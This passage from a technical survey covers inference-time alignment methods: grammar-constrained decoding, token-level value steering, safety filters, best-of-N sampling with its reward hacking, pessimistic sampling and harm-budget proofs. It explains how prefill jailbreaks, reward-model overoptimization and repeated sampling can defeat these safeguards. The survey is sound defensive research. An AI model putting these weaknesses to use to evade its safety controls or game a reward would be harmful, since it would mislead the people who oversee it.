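Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees that output fits a required format, such as JSON or the database language SQL. The developer supplies a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. After each token, a parser (a program that checks text against the grammar) lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid text. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking) and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*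 (2023) points out that the method works with any rule for picking the next token, provided the software can read the model's full next-token distribution.

If the parser has no bugs and the model finishes its answer, the output fits the grammar whatever the user writes. An answer cut off by a length limit is only the beginning of a valid text. Masking takes little compute, and common software for running models includes it.

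A grammar guarantees only the form of the output. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles refund requests, and its grammar allows only "refund", which pays the customer, and "escalate", which passes the case to a person. If the chatbot answers a fraudulent claim with "refund", the output is still valid. The grammar also leaves out "refuse", so the chatbot can't turn down any request, even one that the same model would nearly always refuse without the grammar. A format rule can therefore remove a safety property that developers established by testing the model in free text.

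### How masking distorts whole answers

Masking one token at a time can also make the wrong valid answer likely. Suppose that, for a suspicious claim, the frozen model would write "refuse" with probability 0.90, "escalate" with 0.09 and "refund" with 0.01, but "refuse" is not a valid answer. If "refuse" and "refund" both begin with the token "ref", the parser has to allow "ref" because it could lead to "refund", and the model chooses it with probability 0.91. The only valid continuation is then "und", so the customer gets a refund.

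| Answer | Frozen model | Masked token by token | Frozen model, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| escalate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| refund | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The last column shows the frozen model's probabilities for the valid answers, rescaled to add up to one, which is what most developers would expect from the constraint. To get that result, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the frozen model, continuing from that token without a mask, would complete a valid answer. For "ref" this chance is 0.01/0.91, and for the first token of "escalate" it is 1. The products are 0.01 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.10 and 0.90.

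*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured this distortion in Qwen3-8B by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. The distance is 0.81 in the refund example. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON texts, and reached 0.996 on strings of nested brackets, an extreme test because the unmasked model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string. Masking causes no distortion when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid answer.

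Nie and colleagues also prove that computing this chance exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model to estimate the chance from the parser's current state, using 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar. Averaged over the grammars they tested, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times smaller than with plain masking, and generation took at most 25% longer. An earlier method that draws repeated samples took up to 20 times as long as masking. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a sampler that always returns a valid answer and provably gets closer to the correct distribution the longer it runs. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the weights to choose well under a mask.

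These corrections keep the probability of forbidden tokens at zero, so the format is still guaranteed. They restore the frozen model's own ranking of the valid answers, which may be wrong. In the example, adding "refuse" to the grammar would be a simpler and better fix.

### Scoring unfinished answers

Nobody can write a grammar for honesty or harmlessness, so developers use a score for such goals. The system adds w × score to the logarithm of each token's probability, which multiplies the probability by exp(w × score), and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. This is the tilted distribution again, applied to tokens instead of whole answers.

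To see what the score should be, suppose the system can change only the next token, and the frozen model writes the rest. Each token t then leads to some average final reward, V(t), taken over all the ways the frozen model might continue. The system should choose tokens with a high V while staying close to the frozen model's probabilities, so it maximizes

average V − (1/w) × KL divergence from the frozen model

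The tilted distribution is the solution to this problem when the choice is between whole answers. With tokens in place of answers and V in place of the reward, the same proof gives

new probability of t = frozen probability of t × exp(w × V(t)) ÷ Z

Here Z is a sum over the vocabulary, which software can compute. The right score for a partial answer is therefore its expected future reward, and a function that estimates this is called a value function. In the refund example, valid answers have a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0, so the expected reward is the chance of a valid completion.

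Suppose the frozen model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. A safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0. Answers that begin with "Sure" turn out safe half the time, so V = 0.5. Those that begin with "Sorry" turn out safe 95% of the time, so V = 0.95. With w = 5, the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.60 to 0.14.

The derivation assumed that the system would not intervene again. To match the tilted distribution over whole answers, the correct multiplier is the average of exp(w × final reward), which would leave "Sure" at 0.44. This figure is higher because later interventions could still turn an answer that begins with "Sure" into a safe one. The two multipliers are nearly equal when w is small.

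A reward model trained on finished answers scores a fragment as if the answer stopped there, rather than estimating how good the finished answer will be. "That depends on" is a poor answer but could begin an excellent one, and a polite opening can lead to dangerous instructions. Fragments also differ from the complete texts in the reward model's training data.

### Where the score comes from

Researchers have tried several sources for the score. GeDi and FUDGE (both 2021) use classifiers. FUDGE's classifier predicts from a partial text whether the finished text will have a desired property, so it is a kind of value function. DExperts (2021) uses two smaller models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text, and raises the probability of tokens that the expert favours more than the anti-expert does. This needs no reward model, but the contrast between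 the two models measures how typical a token is of desirable text and doesn't predict how the finished answer will turn out.

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a value function on the rewards for complete answers. ARGS, published in 2024, can avoid that training by applying an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text.

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these two sources on Qwen3-1.7B, steering every token. A separate reward model scored the results on 100 ordinary instructions and 100 harmful requests.

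| Score used for steering | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | −6.47 |
| Reward model for finished answers (ARGS) | −9.57 | −3.51 |
| Trained value function | 5.53 | 16.25 |

The finished-answer reward made the model slightly safer and much less helpful, but it does better in some settings. When Lin and Zhang used ARGS with an 8-billion-weight Llama model already trained as an assistant, successful attacks fell from 54.0% to 43.1% and accuracy on hard exam questions rose from 44.1% to 51.4%. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, accuracy on those questions fell slightly. A reward model for finished answers can work as a stand-in, but a developer would have to test it with each combination of models.

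A value function takes more preparation. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* that an earlier method, RE-Control, used 349,000 prompts to collect its training data. Hu and colleagues used about 117,000 prompt-answer pairs, and training took a few hours on one high-end chip.

Their data gave only one reward per finished answer, so they also had to choose how to score partial answers. Training every partial answer's score to predict that reward made the scores nearly uniform after the first few tokens. They instead required only the average score over an answer to match its reward, so scores could vary between tokens. When they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" into the middle of answers, the trained model scored those tokens clearly lower than the rest. This is useful for steering, but a true value function's scores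 should stay low after the phrase, because the nonsense remains in the answer and lowers the expected final reward.

### Intervening at fewer tokens

Steering every token is slow. Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates for each token with a value model as large as the main model takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Their method, SIA, intervenes only where the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many are about equally likely.

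Results were usually best when SIA steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% was enough to match the best of eight complete answers, with roughly twice the computation of ordinary generation instead of eight times. Holding the value model in memory also roughly doubles the memory the system needs.

SIA's gain in quality is clearer for helpfulness than for safety. GPT-4o rated Qwen3-4B's answers to ordinary instructions 7.17 out of 10 without steering, 7.18 with every token steered and 7.69 with SIA. On harmful requests the scores were 6.63, 9.56 and 9.34, so SIA's sparse steering saved computation but didn't make the answers safer than full steering. SIA also intervened at a larger share of tokens on harmful requests. Uncertainty is only a rough sign of danger, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack makes the model confident in a harmful continuation, a rule that intervenes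 only when the model is uncertain may not intervene at all.

Another way to save computation is to concentrate it on the beginning of the answer. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) generates answers in blocks, drawing several candidates for each block and keeping the best. With the same total budget, drawing more candidates for early blocks worked better than spreading them evenly, and drawing more for late blocks worked worst. This held for harmlessness, positive film reviews and school mathematics. On one set of harmful questions, GPT-4.1 rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers with this method above the unmodified model's 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the best of 30 complete answers. Hu and colleagues likewise found that steering only the first tokens worked fairly well for safety, but the gains soon levelled off and answers to ordinary instructions got worse.

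Lin and Zhang's attack exploits the importance of the opening by supplying the first words of a compliant reply. Their defence, GGRO, also intervenes at uncertain tokens, but it inserts a "nudging" token rather than just reweighting the model's likely choices. It chooses this token using the gradient of the reward, which estimates how the reward would change if a token were different. The model then continues writing until the next uncertain point. GGRO tries this up to eight times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

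This reduced the attack success rate on the 8-billion-weight model to 26.2%, compared with 34.3% for best-of-64. Without the gradients, the same procedure had a rate of 38.0%. Nudging tokens made up about 10% of the text. The steered model refused 3.6% of harmless requests, fewer than the unmodified model (6.0%) but more than best-of-64 (0.4%). On a 3-billion-weight model with a weaker reward model, the attack success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%. Because the steered model and the reward model were both changed, the test can't show which caused the smaller gain.

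Whether GGRO is faster than best-of-64 depends on the task. In Lin and Zhang's set-up, GGRO took 252 minutes to produce 100 short chat answers and best-of-64 took 201. On 100 exam questions that needed long answers, GGRO took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293.

### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

Exponential reweighting leaves some probability on every token and is sensitive to errors in the score. If each estimate of V can be off by 0.1 and w = 10, the next-token distribution can be wrong by up to 0.46 in total variation distance. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) replaces the reweighting with a threshold. A small classifier reads the model's activations and predicts the chance that the finished answer will be safe. If a sampled token takes this prediction below the threshold, the system rejects the token and draws another.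 In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.6 removes "Sure". Errors in the prediction matter only when they move a token across the threshold.

With a perfect value function, the filter provably never lowers the chance of a safe answer for any prompt and keeps that chance at or above the threshold throughout the answer, provided at least one acceptable token always exists.

A third result limits how often the filter disturbs answers that would have been safe without it. Suppose the frozen model answers safely 90% of the time and the threshold is 0.3. Of the answers whose predicted safety ever falls below 0.3, at least 70% turn out unsafe. Since only 10% of answers are unsafe, at most 10%/0.7, or about 14%, can cross the threshold. At most 30% of those turn out safe, which is about 4.3% of all answers, or just under 5% of the safe ones.

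These proofs no longer apply to a learned classifier, because it isn't perfect. Einbinder and colleagues recover the third property by calibration. They run the classifier on safe answers it hasn't seen and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, α, would trigger the filter. This works for any classifier, as long as later safe answers come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. It limits needless interventions but, unlike the harm budget in Chittepu and colleagues' proof, doesn't limit how many unsafe answers get through. With a bad classifier, the threshold has to be so low that the filter does little.

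The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a set of chat prompts that includes many harmful ones. The frozen model's answers were harmless 84% of the time.

| Limit on needless interventions (α) | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Answers unchanged (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83 | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 47.5 | 64 | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44 | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31 | 57.4 |
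| 85% | 96.0 | 42.0 | 13 | 44.7 |

At the strictest limit, the filter preserved most answers but did not measurably improve safety. At a limit of 65%, it removed about three quarters of the unsafe answers. The fall in helpfulness is probably less serious than it looks, because the judging model was told to count help with a crime as helpful. At the highest setting, 68% of answers included at least one point where all 40 candidate tokens failed. The system then uses the candidate with the highest prediction, so even this "hard" threshold is not always enforced.

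On three sets of prompts, 92.5% to 93.5% of the filter's answers were harmless, compared with 79.5% to 90.5% for controlled decoding with the same classifier. However, the same Llama model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so the classifier may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. People agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the 280 examples they checked.

A filter that improves answers on average can still make a particular answer worse. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, the frozen model answered a question about petrol bombs by suggesting a safer interest, but with the filter it began to describe how to make one.

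### Where token-level control fails

Small changes accumulate over a long answer. The KL divergence between the steered and frozen policies is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a thousand tokens, compared with about 0.33 for the tilted distribution in the medicine example at w = 1. A token that looks like a minor change when chosen may also redirect everything that follows. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, analyse steering applied just before the model computes its token scores. Their formula for limiting the total divergence ignores the effect of each change on later text. They prove that this approximation is accurate when the changes are small, but their bound on the error adds up contributions from every steered position.

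The score is also least reliable where it matters most, on partial answers unlike those the value function learned from. Both attackers and the steering itself can produce such answers. Even on familiar kinds of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues' classifier gave probabilities that were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Hu and colleagues stopped test answers at 256 tokens, so their results give little evidence about agents that write for hours. Lin and Zhang tested a fixed opening phrase, not an attacker who could study the reward model and search for text that it overrates.

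All these methods also need access that many developers don't have. A mask or a token score requires the next-token probabilities, and Einbinder and colleagues' classifier requires the activations as well. A company that runs a closed model can apply such controls on its own servers and offer them to customers, who have to trust that it applies them correctly. Without that service, a developer can check an answer only after it is finished.

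## What happens when a system samples many answers and returns the best-scoring one?

Best-of-N draws N answers from the frozen model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. It needs only finished answers, so developers can use it with a closed model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for the resulting policy. Let F be the probability that one answer from the frozen model scores no higher than a particular answer y, and let G be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If different answers never tie, the system returns y whenever none of the N answers beats y and at least one of them is y. This gives

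probability of returning y = F^N − G^N

In the medicine example, suppose the reward model ranks the three answers correctly. A system with N = 16 then returns the careless answer only when all 16 samples are careless, which has probability 0.90^16, or about 0.19.

| Answer | Frozen model | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Vague | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
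| Careful | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

Only the order of the scores matters here. In the tilted distribution, by contrast, doubling every score changes the result.

### How far best-of-N moves from the frozen model

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the frozen model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Many earlier papers had used this expression as the exact value. For N = 16 the bound is about 1.84 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), while the true divergence in the medicine example is 1.44 nats.

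The gap between the expression and the true divergence can be much larger. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with N. The expression is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as is usual with long texts.

The bound grows slowly with N, reaching only 5.9 nats at N = 1,000, however long the answers are. The divergence caused by token-level steering, by contrast, adds up over a long answer. Researchers often treat a small divergence as a sign that a model has kept most of its abilities, and by this measure best-of-N preserves them well.

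### Why a small divergence doesn't prevent large errors

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and the logarithm compresses large ratios. For N = 1,000 samples with no tied scores, the average logarithm is 5.9, but the average ratio is N²/(2N − 1), or about 500. The top-scoring answers become up to 1,000 times as likely. These answers are rare in the frozen model's output, so a reward model can score them inaccurately and still be accurate on average.

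Suppose one answer in 10,000 is confident nonsense that the reward model gives its highest score, and the model scores every other answer correctly. The system returns the nonsense whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens 0.16% of the time at N = 16, 9.5% at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 10,000. Even at N = 10,000, the KL bound is only 8.2 nats.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N sampling to the winner's curse in auctions. When many bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest estimate is usually too high, and the winner overpays. Choosing the best-scoring of N answers likewise tends to select one whose score is too high, even if the reward model's errors are random.

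### Quality rises, then falls

If the errors among the top scores are bad enough, sampling more answers eventually makes the returned answer worse on average. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top-scoring 5% of answers have a true quality of 0. With N samples, the returned answer's average percentile is N/(N + 1), and its average true quality is N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1).

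| N | Average score percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A developer who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model to represent true quality. As they optimized against an imperfect proxy, the gold score rose to a maximum and then fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N went through this rise and fall at smaller KL divergences. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, which is further evidence that limiting KL divergence doesn't prevent reward hacking.

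Better reward models raise the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 human-style comparisons and tested each with values of N up to 8,192. The gain at the best N grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain requires a much larger increase in data.

For a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N, a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues shows that true quality changes direction at most once as N increases. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues describe the rise and fall as inevitable, although their theorem also allows the other three patterns.

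Even this is too general, because the theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose answers in the bottom half of the scores and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles have quality 1, and all others have quality 0. Average quality then falls from 0.59 at N = 1 to 0.39 at N = 5, rises to 0.71 at N = 25, and falls to almost zero at N = 1,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is a reasonable assumption for many reward models.

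### Choosing N with some trusted scores

Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means relying on the reward model only up to the point where it stops being useful. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with both a reward-model score and a trusted score, perhaps from a more expensive judge. It then solves for N, the number of answers to sample, at which average true quality stops rising. When the reward model was always at odds with true quality, the best choice was to use the frozen model alone.

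Another way to hedge is to choose among the N answers at random, with weights that rise exponentially with score. Phan and colleagues analysed this method, known as soft best-of-N. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made a reward model's scores run opposite to true quality for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen setting achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the frozen model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average score.

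Trusted scores are often scarce. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each N from logged data with only one trusted score per prompt. This requires knowing how many times likelier best-of-N makes each logged answer, which is about N × u^(N − 1) for an answer at score percentile u (from 0 to 1). The method estimates this ratio by comparing the answer's score with those of fresh samples. Because the estimate needs only samples and their scores, the method also works with closed models.

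The cautious selection rule computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement for each N, the number of answers sampled. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is positive. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, still rises and then falls as N grows. In tests on these problems, the rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy. Always using N = 256 often did worse than the frozen model.

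### Coverage and the best possible result

Even with the best choice of N, another selection method might do better than best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what any such method can achieve on a single prompt. The method can sample answers from the frozen model and has access to each answer's score and probability, but not to its true reward.

The reward model's quality is measured by its mean squared error, ε², which is the average of (score − true reward)² over answers from the frozen model. The system's performance is measured by its regret, which is the average true reward of some better policy, called the comparator, minus the system's average true reward.

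The coverage coefficient, C, measures how well the frozen model covers the comparator's answers. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the frozen model, averaged over the comparator's answers. If the comparator always gives the careful answer about the medicine, and the frozen model gives it 1% of the time, C = 1/0.01 = 100. If the frozen model gave that answer half the time, C would be 2.

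Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, and any C of at least 16 that the frozen model allows, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.0004, the bound is 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. It is this large because the errors may be concentrated where they matter most. For example, an average squared error of 0.0004 could come from an error of 0.2 on the 1% of answers that are careful and no error on the rest, since 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. Drawing more samples can't help, because it doesn't provide the missing information about true quality. The bound describes a worst case, so a particular system may do better.

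For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, and N large enough relative to C, they show that, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The term with N in the denominator covers the risk of not sampling a good enough answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The other term, which covers reward hacking, grows because the average ratio between the two policies' probabilities is roughly proportional to N, which amplifies the reward model's errors. With ε² = 0.0004, this term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 2,500.

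Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-N grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors, so this growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. They also show that for every N there is a case with small C where regret is at least about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N falls short because N controls both how widely the system searches and how strongly it relies on the reward model.

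This method can match the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the comparator doesn't make any single answer vastly more likely than the frozen model does. This condition is stricter than the one set by C, which limits only the average ratio between the two probabilities. The two conditions can coincide when answers are simply right or wrong.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate settings for search and trust. It aims for the policy

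new probability = frozen probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets how cautious the system is and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, while the tilted distribution's multiplier rises exponentially, so one very high score has much less influence. This policy maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a penalty based on the squared ratio between the new and old probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, it heavily penalizes a policy that makes a few answers hundreds of times likelier.

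In the medicine example, where the scores are 0, 1 and 3, setting β = 0.05 gives λ = 0.7. The multipliers are 0 for the careless answer, 0.3/0.05 = 6 for the vague one and 2.3/0.05 = 46 for the careful one, so the new probabilities are 0, 0.54 and 0.46.

To sample from this policy, the system first draws N answers and uses them to estimate λ. It then goes through N answers and accepts each one with probability equal to its multiplier divided by 46, the highest possible multiplier. It always accepts a careful answer, accepts a vague one 13% of the time and never accepts a careless one. If it rejects all N, which happens about 0.4% of the time at N = 256, it returns one more answer without checking it. Drawing more answers makes this fallback rarer but doesn't push the policy further towards the highest scores.

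With the right β, the method's regret is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound. For any fixed β, a guarantee still holds as N grows. The right β depends on C and ε, which developers don't usually know, so they still have to tune β.

Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem and repeatedly drew samples of up to 8,192 from them. With OASST, a small reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell while the scores kept rising. The pessimistic method's accuracy rose and didn't fall. The table shows the change in accuracy at N = 8,192, as a percentage of the frozen model's accuracy, with OASST and with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model.

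| Frozen model | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimistic, OASST | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimistic, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |

Pessimism prevented harm from the weak reward model but lost some of the benefit of the strong one. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left N, the number of samples, at its maximum. When they tuned N as well, best-of-N did about as well as pessimism. They attribute this to the tasks being scored as either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal.

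### Is best-of-N optimal after all?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Adam Block is an author of both papers. The two results rest on different assumptions, so they don't formally contradict each other.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's error | Average squared difference from the true reward | How often it ranks two of the frozen model's answers differently from the true reward |
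| Performance | Average true reward | Win rate: how often the returned answer is truly better than one from the frozen model |
| Distance from the comparator | Average probability ratio, C | How far probability ratios exceed a limit, M |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall well short of the best possible method | Matches the best possible method up to a logarithmic factor |

Both the error and the win rate count a tie as half. If the comparator never makes an answer more than M times as likely as the frozen model does, the distance between the two is zero under Sriraman and Block's measure.

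They argue that their measures fit practice better than squared error does. Doubling all the scores doesn't change which answer best-of-N returns, but it can greatly change the squared error. Developers also usually train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so nobody observes a true numerical reward, and one may not exist.

A win rate doesn't measure how much worse a losing answer is. A system that gives a slightly better answer 99 times out of 100 and a dangerous one the other time has a win rate of 99%. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small ranking error doesn't guarantee a small loss of average true reward. Win rate is a sensible measure for writing style or general helpfulness, but for safety the size of the loss matters, so Huang and colleagues' measure is more informative if the reward scale reflects the harm.

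Under either set of assumptions, best-of-N can suffer from reward hacking when N is too large. As a fix, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers, keeping the top N/M by score, and returning one of these at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the system would choose among the top 50. Their bound on the loss of win rate contains a term that grows with M and one that shrinks with N, so drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee.

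In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 5% of answers are worthless, choosing at random from the top quarter (M = 4) gives an average quality of about 0.68 for any large N, compared with 0.62 for best-of-N with the best choice of N. But with M = 20, the system would choose only among the worthless answers, so the developer still has to decide how far to trust the reward model. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers can tune N.

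### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

All these methods treat answers with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other is strange. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) presents a method that lowers the scores of strange answers. A small network is trained to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the frozen model. Its predictions tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of answers. The system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score and then applies best-of-N.

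They call the method caution because it reverses a reinforcement learning technique that uses prediction error to reward curiosity. They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on Llama-3.2-3B with the OASST reward model. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. "Familiarity only" returns the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model's score.

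| Test | Reward model only | With caution | Familiarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced reward hacking on GSM8K, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, still fell by 7.5 percentage points. The system did better on both of the harder tests when it ignored the reward model. A penalty can limit the damage from a bad reward model without supplying the information that model lacks.

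On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 answers, and the caution penalty moved it to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The long solution had also ignored the required format, which probably made it look unfamiliar.

Penalising unusual answers is risky when the frozen model's usual behaviour is the problem. The model rarely gives the careful answer about the medicine, so the penalty could favour the careless one. Yu and colleagues expect their results to extend to safety, but they tested only reasoning tasks.

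A system can also combine several reward models so that it depends less on the errors of any one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* does this with calibrated weights and also adjusts the frozen model's temperature. It reports less reward hacking on mathematics and on questions about images.

### What the proofs promise

Huang and colleagues' guarantees concern the average true reward for a given prompt, so they still allow an occasional very bad answer, as does the harm budget in Chittepu and colleagues' proof. The guarantees also depend on the reward model's error for that prompt, while developers usually measure error over a collection of prompts. An attacker can look for prompts on which the error is much larger than usual.

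Schweisthal and colleagues prove a guarantee for their selection rule that is easier to apply because it compares the system directly with the frozen model. Given enough data, the chosen number of sampled answers, N, performs no worse than N = 1 with at least the probability the developer has set, such as 95%. But the guarantee covers only average performance over prompts like those in the data, so a system could meet it by improving answers to most questions while making answers about medicines worse.

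Performance also depends on what the frozen model could already produce. Even with a perfect reward model, a system needs 459 samples to have a 99% chance of drawing a careful answer that has probability 0.01. If the probability were one in a million, it would need about 4.6 million. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves more generally that, with an accurate reward, good coverage is enough for best-of-N to come close to the comparator, and that for some rewards good coverage is also necessary.

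Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-N is also an effective jailbreaking method, since an attacker can sample many answers and keep the most harmful one. When a developer uses best-of-N, harmful answers become less common only if the reward model gives them low scores. If all N answers are harmful, the system still returns one of them. A system with a separate safety filter could refuse to return any of them, but it would need a different kind of proof.

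## Can a frozen model's answers be proved safe?

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of this kind. "Almost surely" means with probability one, so the guarantee rules out the occasional terrible answer that a guarantee about average quality, like those for best-of-N, would allow. The journal version has a slightly more cautious title, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026). The theorems and results described here are from the February 2025 version.

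### A budget for harm

Ji and colleagues treat writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, incurs a cost and moves to a new state. Here the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The task cost is low when the answer is helpful. The constraint limits a second cost, for harm, predicted by a cost model trained on people's judgements of which answers are more harmful.

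Most methods of this type limit the average harm cost over all answers. Ji and colleagues instead require every answer to stay within a fixed budget, which they enforce by adding the remaining budget to the state. Suppose the budget is 10 and the first three sentences have harm costs of 1, 3 and 7. The remaining budget falls to 9, then 6, then −1. Once the budget runs out, the answer's total cost becomes infinite, however helpful the rest of it is. The full version also gives later harm costs slightly less weight.

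Adding the remaining budget to the state lets the system apply a rule about whole answers while it is still writing. A sentence with a harm score of 5 is acceptable if 9 units of the budget remain, but not if only 2 do.

### What the theorem proves

The aim is to find the policy with the lowest average total cost. Ji and colleagues prove that if this policy's average cost is finite, it stays within the budget with probability one. Going over budget counts as an infinite cost, so any chance of it, however small, would make the average infinite.

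The theorem applies only if some policy can always stay within the budget. A chatbot can usually meet this condition with a short refusal, provided the cost model rates the refusal as low in harm.

Another of their theorems justifies using a small network that reads the model's internal state (its activations), instead of the text, to judge unfinished answers. The best policy that uses only this state is also the best for the original problem, among policies that depend on the text through that state.

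These theorems are about the best policy, which a real system has to find or approximate. They also define harm as whatever the cost model measures. If the cost model assigns a harm cost of 2 to instructions for making a poison, the best policy may return them and the theorem still holds.

### From the theorem to a working system

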